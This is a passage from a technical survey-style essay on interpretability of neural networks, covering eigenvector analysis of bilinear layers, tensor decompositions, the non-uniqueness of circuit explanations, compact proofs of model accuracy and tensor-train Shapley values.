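The leading eigenvectors are also easy to recognize when drawn as images. For the digit 5, the first two positive ones detect the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom of the digit. The negative ones are less clear but generally match strokes that a 5 doesn't have. For clothes, many leading eigenvectors detect edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. Separately trained networks learned similar patterns, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 for the top eigenvector.

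A second test, with a known answer, came from a public challenge in which a network had learned to label digit images "true" if they resembled a secret image or its photographic negative, and "false" otherwise. Earlier researchers had solved the challenge using several methods, the original data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the difference between its two outputs. One eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, and its eigenvector was the secret image, a handwritten 1.

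This shows that the method can recover an algorithm from weights alone, but the task suited it unusually well. A squared comparison gives the same result for a pattern and its negative, which is almost exactly the rule the network had to learn. The method also doesn't apply to the network in the original challenge, which wasn't bilinear.

In the main causal test, Pearce and colleagues built faint masks from the eigenvectors of one digit, without running the network, and added them to images of other digits. Masks for the digit 3 lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the network misread more digits as 3. Pearce and colleagues had to correct the masks for overlap between the eigenvectors of different digits, because otherwise a mask for one digit would partly activate others. After this correction, the mask for 3 no longer looks like a 3.

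In a network trained without added noise, some eigenvectors depended on pixels at the edge of the image, which are nearly always blank. A mask confined to those pixels made the network misclassify images, so the eigenvectors had exposed a weakness that accuracy on ordinary images would not reveal.

### How a small language model handles "not"

Output directions are obvious in a digit classifier but not in the middle layers of a language model. For a six-layer model trained on children's stories, Pearce and colleagues took the directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns a large dictionary of features and represents each activation with a few of them.

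Two features in the fourth layer respond to words such as "not" and "never". One raises the probability of positive words such as "good", and the other of negative words such as "bad". Pearce and colleagues examined the one that favors positive words. The weights make it active when a negation appears together with a feature that favors negative words, but neither input has much effect alone.

The matrix for this feature has two eigenvalues that stand out, 0.62 and −0.66. As in the $x_1x_2$ example, they are nearly equal and opposite, and the layer approximately computes $ns$ as a difference between two squares, where $n$ is the strength of the negation and $s$ is the strength of the negative sentiment. Sentiment alone activates both eigenvectors equally, so their contributions cancel.

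The two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activity, or 0.76 when the feature was active. Even the higher figure leaves about 42 percent of the variance unexplained. Pearce and colleagues chose this example because it was clear, and they did not test it by changing the circuit in the running model.

They also examined many features in this model and in two larger ones with 162 million and 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's activity. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features. These figures cover only inputs on which the feature was active, and the correlations were generally lower elsewhere.

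### What else lowers the rank

Part of the low rank comes from how the networks are trained. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removes the long tail of small eigenvalues in the digit networks without changing the eigenvectors much. Pearce and colleagues used a weight decay of 1.0 for these networks, ten times as much as for their language models. The effect of adding noise to the images is less clear. They report in the main text that noise lowers the rank, but the measurements in their appendix show more important eigenvectors with noise.

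Moving the digits around during training raises the rank, because the network detects the same stroke in several places and has a separate eigenvector for each place. A person might call all of these one concept, so the rank isn't a count of concepts.

In the language models, the rank also depends on the sparse autoencoder. Pearce and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same layer of the 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the one before. The average correlation for two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the language model's weights did not change. The low rank is therefore a property of the layer together with a particular choice of output directions. The autoencoders' error, a standard measure of their quality, improved only from 0.17 to 0.15, so it barely distinguishes good choices of directions from bad ones.

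### Three layers at once

*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* finds low rank in its three-layer house-number network only when the canonical form treats the network as a whole. In that form, the researchers could remove about 70 percent of the internal dimensions with no loss of accuracy, and about 90 percent with a small loss. They suspect that the remaining directions, about 14 per layer apart from the constant, reflect how much the photographs vary.

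As with a matrix product state, the error from truncation is bounded. The network, unfolded as a tree, has 15 places to cut. The error in the whole tensor stays below 1 percent if each cut discards less than about seven parts in a million of the total squared weight. This bound doesn't cover the accuracy or the loss. The loss dipped after the researchers had removed about 90 percent of the dimensions, and they aren't sure why. They suggest that removing only some of the network's accidental correlations upsets the balance among the rest, while removing all of them helps.

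Because the first two layers are nearly linear, the researchers could trace the leading eigenvectors of the last layer back to the image, where they look like digits. But a few leading directions don't explain every decision. For one photograph of a 3 that resembles a 9, the strongest positive evidence came from a feature for 9. The network still answered 3 because many weak negative features together lowered the score for 9. Keeping only the leading directions can therefore preserve average accuracy while removing the features that determined a particular answer.

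Memory limits how far the algorithm can scale, because it has to store each layer's tensor in full. A layer with 256 features needs about 17 million numbers, but one with 4,096 needs about 69 billion.

### Low rank that appears only on request

Researchers can also look for low-rank structure in a model's activations instead of its weights, which allows them to study ordinary language models. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, did this with Qwen 3.5, in a version with 0.8 billion parameters. A standard sparse autoencoder describes an activation $x$ as a sum of directions. Theirs describes the table of all products of two entries of $x$ as a sum of matrices. Each feature $i$ has a symmetric matrix $W_i$, and its activity is

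$$z_i = x^{\top} W_i\, x$$

A feature can therefore respond to a shape rather than a single direction. For example, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ has rank 2 and depends only on distance from the origin in a plane, so it can pick out a circle.

Of the three kinds of feature compared, the simplest squares the match with one direction. Composite features combine a few such squares, and unrestricted features can combine any number. The unrestricted features reconstructed the activations best and the single-direction features worst.

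Five dimensions were enough to capture most of the composite features. But the training procedure had set 99.9 percent of the possible connections to zero, leaving each feature with only about 16 squares on average. Without this restriction, the features consistently had high rank. Dooms and colleagues conclude that the low-rank structure doesn't emerge unless the method requires it.

Some of the composite features are easy to recognize. One responds to years. Another responds positively to "for" in "for example" and negatively to "for" elsewhere. A third arranges uses of the word "drug" between common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol. Dooms and colleagues picked these examples by hand and have not yet tested the effect of removing a feature from the running model.

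They also compared autoencoders that differed only in how strongly training favored sparse activity. Individual features agreed by only 15 to 50 percent, but the spaces they covered agreed by more than 90 percent when the settings were similar. Researchers can therefore be fairly confident about which part of the activation space matters and still disagree about how to divide it into features.

### More features than directions

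Language models seem to represent many more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Dooms and colleagues argue that the activations therefore usually fill all the available dimensions, and that rank-based methods miss much of their structure. Take three features in a plane, each represented by an arrow 120 degrees from the others:

$$f_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac12 \\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f_3 = \begin{pmatrix} -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}$$

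A layer that squares the match with each arrow and adds the results has the matrix

$$f_1f_1^{\top} + f_2f_2^{\top} + f_3f_3^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rank is 2, although there are three features. Both eigenvalues are 1.5, so any two perpendicular directions are valid eigenvectors, and the matrix does not determine the original arrows.

Eigenvectors can mix features even when there are enough dimensions for all of them. Suppose a layer uses only two features, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are about 53 degrees apart. Adding their squared matches gives eigenvalues of 1.6 and 0.4. The first eigenvector points along (2, 1), halfway between the features, and the second is perpendicular to it, as the method requires, so neither is a feature. In the negation circuit, researchers could interpret the sum and difference only because the sparse autoencoder had already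 separated negation and sentiment into different features.

A tensor with three legs offers a possible way around this. A matrix splits into outer products in many ways unless we require the parts to be perpendicular, but a three-legged tensor can have a unique split without that requirement. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* gives a sufficient condition, due to Joseph Kruskal. For a three-legged tensor with $R$ parts, the split is unique, apart from the order and scaling of the parts, if

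$$k_1 + k_2 + k_3 \ge 2R + 2$$

Here $k_1$ is the largest number such that any $k_1$ of the vectors on the first leg are independent, and $k_2$ and $k_3$ are defined the same way for the other two legs. If every leg has size 10, the condition can hold for up to 14 parts, so it allows some superposition.

Finding the smallest number of parts is NP-hard, and a best approximation with a given number of parts may not exist. With legs of size 512, the condition can guarantee a unique split into at most 767 parts, which is too few for the children's story model that Pearce and colleagues studied, where each layer has 2,048 neurons. Even a unique part may not be interpretable to a person. Pearce and colleagues suggest applying sparse dictionary learning to the weight tensor instead, which would also drop the perpendicular requirement.

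### Smaller models, no mechanisms

Engineers also split the weights of trained language models into tensor networks to save memory. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* describes several successes, including TensorLLM and KnGPT. TensorLLM groups a layer's attention weights into a tensor with four legs and compresses it without using any data. On GPT-J and LLaMA 2, the compressed models were more accurate than the originals. KnGPT shrank GPT-2 with Kronecker products and then retrained it. The retrained model made better predictions than a well-known compressed version of the same size.

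These methods turn large arrays of numbers into smaller ones. They show that a model can manage with fewer numbers, but not what any part of it does. According to the survey, the factors don't automatically correspond to topics, grammatical roles or other meaningful variables. For instance, a tensor train can be read as a hidden Markov model only if its entries are non-negative and properly normalized, which they rarely are in language models.

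Closely approximating the weights doesn't guarantee that the model behaves the same way either. For example, suppose a layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1. Dropping the smaller singular value keeps 99.99 percent of the squared weight. But if a typical input is (0.01, 100), the output changes from (0.1, 10) to (0.1, 0), losing almost everything the layer contributed. The survey cites work by Zagitov and colleagues showing that this mismatch is a problem in language models and that light retraining recovers only part of the lost quality. Some newer methods avoid the mismatch by measuring the error on real activations.

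Saving memory also doesn't always save time. In the survey's own tests, the compact versions of GPT-2 took 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as the ordinary model to process one text at a time, even with optimized code. With 32 texts at once, the tensor train version took 67 milliseconds, compared with 86 for the ordinary model, and the other compact versions took about as long as the ordinary model.

Compression research can still suggest where to look for learned structure. The survey reports that Krishnan and Schulz treated the stored keys and values of Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-13B as tensors with separate legs for layers, heads, tokens and features. The layer and head legs had nearly full rank, while the token and feature legs had more redundancy, especially in the keys. So the heads in these models don't seem to be near copies of one another, but we can't tell from this measurement how they differ.

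The survey counts only three substantive works that use tensor methods for interpretability: the bilinear layers of Pearce and colleagues, the frozen tensors of Atad and colleagues, and PolySAE. PolySAE is a sparse autoencoder that adds products of two or three features to its reconstruction, so that it can distinguish a compound concept from two concepts that happen to occur together. This takes about 3 percent more parameters on the smallest GPT-2. The survey's count is low because it omits the three-layer image network and the bilinear autoencoders. The survey categorizes Taylor's diagrams separately because their contribution is purely notational. It also suggests that thinking about possible contractions and factorizations in diagrams "can reveal new mechanisms", but it gives no example.

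## When a decomposition counts as an explanation

One function can have many exact decompositions. Each gives a correct diagram, but the diagrams can suggest quite different accounts of how the function works. The case for diagrams assumes that a diagram shows the structure of the mechanism. Correctness alone doesn't establish this, so we need some other way to decide which decomposition is an explanation.

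### Two exact drawings of one matrix

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its weights are

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

We can factor $M$ exactly in either of these ways:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 1.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

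In the first factorization, the layer computes the sum of its two inputs and adds it to each of them. The input (3, 2) gives 3 + 5 = 8 and 2 + 5 = 7. In the second, the layer computes the sum and the difference of the inputs. It adds half the difference to 1.5 times the sum to get the first output, and subtracts half the difference from 1.5 times the sum to get the second. The same input gives 7.5 + 0.5 = 8 and 7.5 − 0.5 = 7.

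Both drawings are two shapes in a row, but the line between the shapes has size 3 in the first and size 2 in the second. A change of gauge can't turn one drawing into the other, because it never changes the size of a line. The choice between the factorizations depends on whether someone wants the smallest internal line, which the second has, or weights of only 0 and 1, which the first has. If the network stores just the four entries of $M$, neither factorization describes a step that the network takes.

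### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured the problem in networks small enough to try every candidate explanation. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates, such as "either input, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

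Researchers usually look for such an algorithm by starting from either the network or a candidate algorithm, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. Starting from the network, they looked for circuits that still compute XOR when the rest of the network is removed, then matched each neuron in the circuit to a logic gate. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. Starting from the algorithm, they took two candidate formulas and looked for neurons whose values matched the intermediate steps, even when they changed those values by hand. Both formulas passed this test, with 159 perfect matches in all.

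These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. The network has only six hidden neurons, so many of the 85 circuits must share most of their parts. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, though only up to about four tasks. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the set to one either.

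In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two very different circuits in GPT-2 for the same task, which is to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob met, and Bob gave a book to" with the right name. They trained a search to find one circuit, then another, with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and share only 96, yet each gets every example right with the rest of the model switched off.

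That doesn't prove that GPT-2 normally uses both circuits. When Chen and colleagues removed one circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46 percent, roughly chance for a choice between two names, even though nearly all of the other circuit remained. A circuit that works in isolation may not do the same job in the full model.

Two different circuits can also carry out the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most token groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The same tests did find a difference in small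 transformers trained to follow two separate rules, so the tests can detect differences. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a language model has low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence is high.

Méloux and colleagues point out that having several explanations may not matter if we only want to predict or control a model. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities and make identical predictions. But someone who claims to have found *the* mechanism needs a reason to prefer one decomposition over the others.

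### Names for the boxes

*Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (explainable AI), by Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), distinguishes a model's syntax from its semantics. The syntax is the model's string diagram, with the rules for composing boxes and wires described earlier. The semantics is a set of possible values for each wire and a particular function for each box. An interpretation then connects both to terms that people understand.

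One of their examples predicts how slippery the ground outside a house will be. The season determines the rainfall and whether the sprinkler is on, these determine how wet the ground is, and the wetness determines how slippery it is. The abstract interpretation names the parts of the drawing, such as calling one wire "sprinkler". The concrete interpretation names values and functions, such as reading 0 as "off" and 1 as "on". The two have to agree, so the interpretation fails if we label a box "average rainfall" but the function inside it returns the average temperature.

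Tull and colleagues state that drawing a model as a diagram doesn't make it interpretable. Anyone can draw a neural network as a huge string diagram, but a transformer's attention heads come with no meanings attached. They also doubt that researchers can attach meanings to all the parts of a network after training, because there is no reason to expect networks to use human concepts.

The definition sets no limit on size, so a set of a million rules counts as fully interpretable if each rule makes sense, even though nobody could understand the whole set at once.

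### Explanations measured in bits

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, add a way to compare explanations. They write the agreement between drawing and behavior as an equation. If $F(f)$ is the function inside a box $f$, then

$$I_S(f) = I_C(F(f))$$

Here $I_S$ assigns an explanation to a box as a part of the diagram, and $I_C$ assigns one to a function based on what it does. The equation rules out labels that don't match behavior, but it is too strict in requiring two boxes that compute the same function to have the same explanation, even if one doubles a price and the other doubles a length. Tull and colleagues avoid this by letting the explanation depend on the wires as well.

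If agreement were the only requirement, we could explain every box as "a mathematical function". Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require faithfulness, which means that we must be able to rebuild each box's function from its explanation, to within a chosen error. They argue that the rebuilt parts then reproduce the behavior of the whole, but this is certain only if the error is zero. If ten boxes in a row each double their input, an error of 0.01 after the first grows to 5.12 after the last.

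Among faithful explanations, they prefer the shortest. Their measure of complexity is the number of bits it takes to describe the wiring, the function in each box, and the meanings of those functions:

$$L = L(\text{wiring}) + \sum_f L(F(f)) + L(\text{meanings})$$

The first two terms depend only on the model, while the third depends on the reader. A compressive refinement redraws the model to shrink the first two terms while keeping the overall function the same, exactly or within a set tolerance.

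The worked example is a linear classifier with 64 inputs and four outputs, two for animals and two for colors. Each weight takes 8 bits and each box or wire takes 16. In the original drawing, half the inputs pass through a bottleneck of four numbers that feeds both the animal part and the color part. The other half also feed directly into the color part. If the color part doesn't use the bottleneck, we can delete that connection, and the drawing then shows two separate mechanisms.

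| Decomposition | Weights | Boxes and wires | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 256 | 3 | 2,096 |
| Both parts read the bottleneck | 208 | 10 | 1,824 |
| Only the animal part reads it | 200 | 9 | 1,744 |
| Bottleneck merged into the animal part | 128 | 7 | 1,136 |

Gauderis and colleagues stop at the third row. But since the classifier is linear, we can also multiply the bottleneck into the animal part, which gives the much shorter description in the last row. This removes four numbers that the original network computed. The shortest description of a function can therefore leave out steps of the mechanism. Gauderis and colleagues recognize that, in general, the more freely we redraw a model, the harder it is to trace the new parts back to the old ones.

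They prove that $L$ is an upper bound on the length of the explanation, but lowering it doesn't necessarily shorten the explanation. A 300-bit explanation might still be 300 bits long after the bound falls from 2,096 to 1,744. They also show that a refinement reduces $L$ exactly when it saves at least as many bits on wiring and functions as it adds on meanings, which follows directly from the definition.

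It is hard to know whether compressed parts will make sense to people. A code that gives shorter descriptions to models people find easier to interpret would guarantee this, but someone would have to know in advance which models those are. Gauderis and colleagues discuss the conjecture that humans can understand most of the important behavior of a system with real knowledge of its task. Much of the hope for compression depends on this conjecture, although their theorems do not.

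Nobody has yet shown that the framework works on a trained language model. The 2026 paper doesn't apply it to any trained network, and the classifier is only an illustration. The paper suggests using tensor networks to automate the search, citing early results that include the three-layer image network.

### Can an explanation shorten a proof?

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses a less subjective test. If we understand how a model works, we should be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input. A good explanation should give a short proof and a guarantee close to the model's true accuracy.

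In one study, 151 small transformers learned to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer, with one attention head and no feed-forward layer. Their average accuracy is 99.92 percent. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues used the path expansion, which splits the model into a direct path, a QK circuit and an OV circuit. Because softmax produces a weighted average, they could prove that a model that is right on certain simple inputs is also right on mixtures of them. The simple inputs contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Further shortcuts use more of what the model has learned, such as the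 fact that attention depends very little on the last number.

| Proof | Operations, roughly | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check simple inputs, using the three paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the learned mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Treat the QK circuit as low rank | 4 million | 67.5% |

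This is good evidence that the structure in a diagram can be useful. Most of the reduction, a factor of about four million, comes from a proof built on the three paths, which a tensor diagram shows directly. That proof also relies on a fact about the trained weights, that the order of the numbers hardly matters.

Low rank helped less, even though the QK circuit is almost perfectly rank 1, with a largest singular value of about 7,800 and a second of about 13. Treating the circuit as rank 1 makes the mechanism much easier to describe, but the proof that does so took no fewer operations and gave a slightly weaker guarantee. Among proofs that treat the circuit as rank 1, the guarantee was tighter for models whose circuit was closer to rank 1, so the quality of the guarantee reflects how accurate the explanation is.

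The main obstacle is that small errors accumulate. Ten independent errors of 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 0.3, but if we don't know the signs, a proof must allow for a total of 1. When Gross and colleagues replaced the embedding, query and key matrices with separate rank-1 approximations, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became useless. A weak guarantee therefore doesn't show that an explanation is wrong, since the models in the table have the same accuracy whichever proof we use.

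Checking every input soon becomes impractical. Gross told Filan, in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, that checking takes about a minute for four numbers but would take roughly as long as training GPT-4 for twenty. He also said that nonlinear steps seem to be the hardest parts of a network to compress, which fits the trouble softmax and activation functions cause in diagrams. The 2024 proofs did not cover feed-forward layers or normalization, and they didn't lead to any new kind of insight into the models.

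*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it. So far, these proofs have succeeded only on small problems. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) notes that later work by Wu and colleagues on group operations, a family that includes modular addition, got a tighter guarantee from a more detailed explanation without lengthening the proof. To avoid writing each proof by hand, the 2026 paper starts from a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several layers at once. For a 33-million-parameter model of children's stories, this method gives a meaningful bound for a single feed-forward layer but not for the whole model. Most of the difficulty is that several features affect the same neuron, so their effects don't simply add up.

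Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for a different guarantee, a limit on how far an interpretable substitute can depart from the original model. They computed such limits for individual layers of GPT-2 under small changes to the input, such as swapping words for synonyms. Retraining one sparse autoencoder to tighten its limit reduced it by about 90 percent. Even then, only two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20 under such changes. Part of the reason may be that GPT-2 itself is fragile, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction 21 percent of the time. Their tools can't yet follow the errors through the full model.

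### Shapley values along a chain

Structure can also reduce the computation needed for an existing kind of explanation. A Shapley value measures how much one input contributes to an output. To calculate it, we reveal the inputs one at a time, averaging over the possible values of those still hidden, and record how much the expected output changes when we reveal the input in question. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders of revealing the inputs.

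Take the product $x_1x_2$, where each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability and both turn out to be 1. The expected output starts at 0.25. Revealing $x_1$ first raises it to 0.5, a change of 0.25. Revealing $x_1$ second raises it from 0.5 to 1, a change of 0.5. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is the average of these two changes, 0.375, and by symmetry $x_2$ has the same value. With 50 inputs, the calculation for each one involves $2^{49}$ subsets of the others, or about 560 trillion.

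Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) show in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* that the weights in this average form a tensor train whose bond dimension is only the square of the number of inputs. If the model and the probability distribution of its inputs are also tensor trains, a computer can contract all three along the chain to get the exact values in polynomial time. With enough parallel processors, the time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size.

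The same result covers decision trees, collections of trees, linear models and linear recurrent networks, because they can all be rewritten as tensor trains. It also covers neural networks whose weights and activations are all 1 or −1, if their layers have limited width. Fixing the number of layers instead leaves the problem hard. For tensor networks of arbitrary shape, the method is exact but may be slow. Transformers aren't among the models with a fast method, and for neural networks in general the problem is NP-hard.

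Shapley values depend only on a model's function, so they can't show which decomposition matches its mechanism. For the matrix $M$ and the input (3, 2), if each input has mean zero, both factorizations give the two inputs Shapley values of 6 and 2 for the first output.
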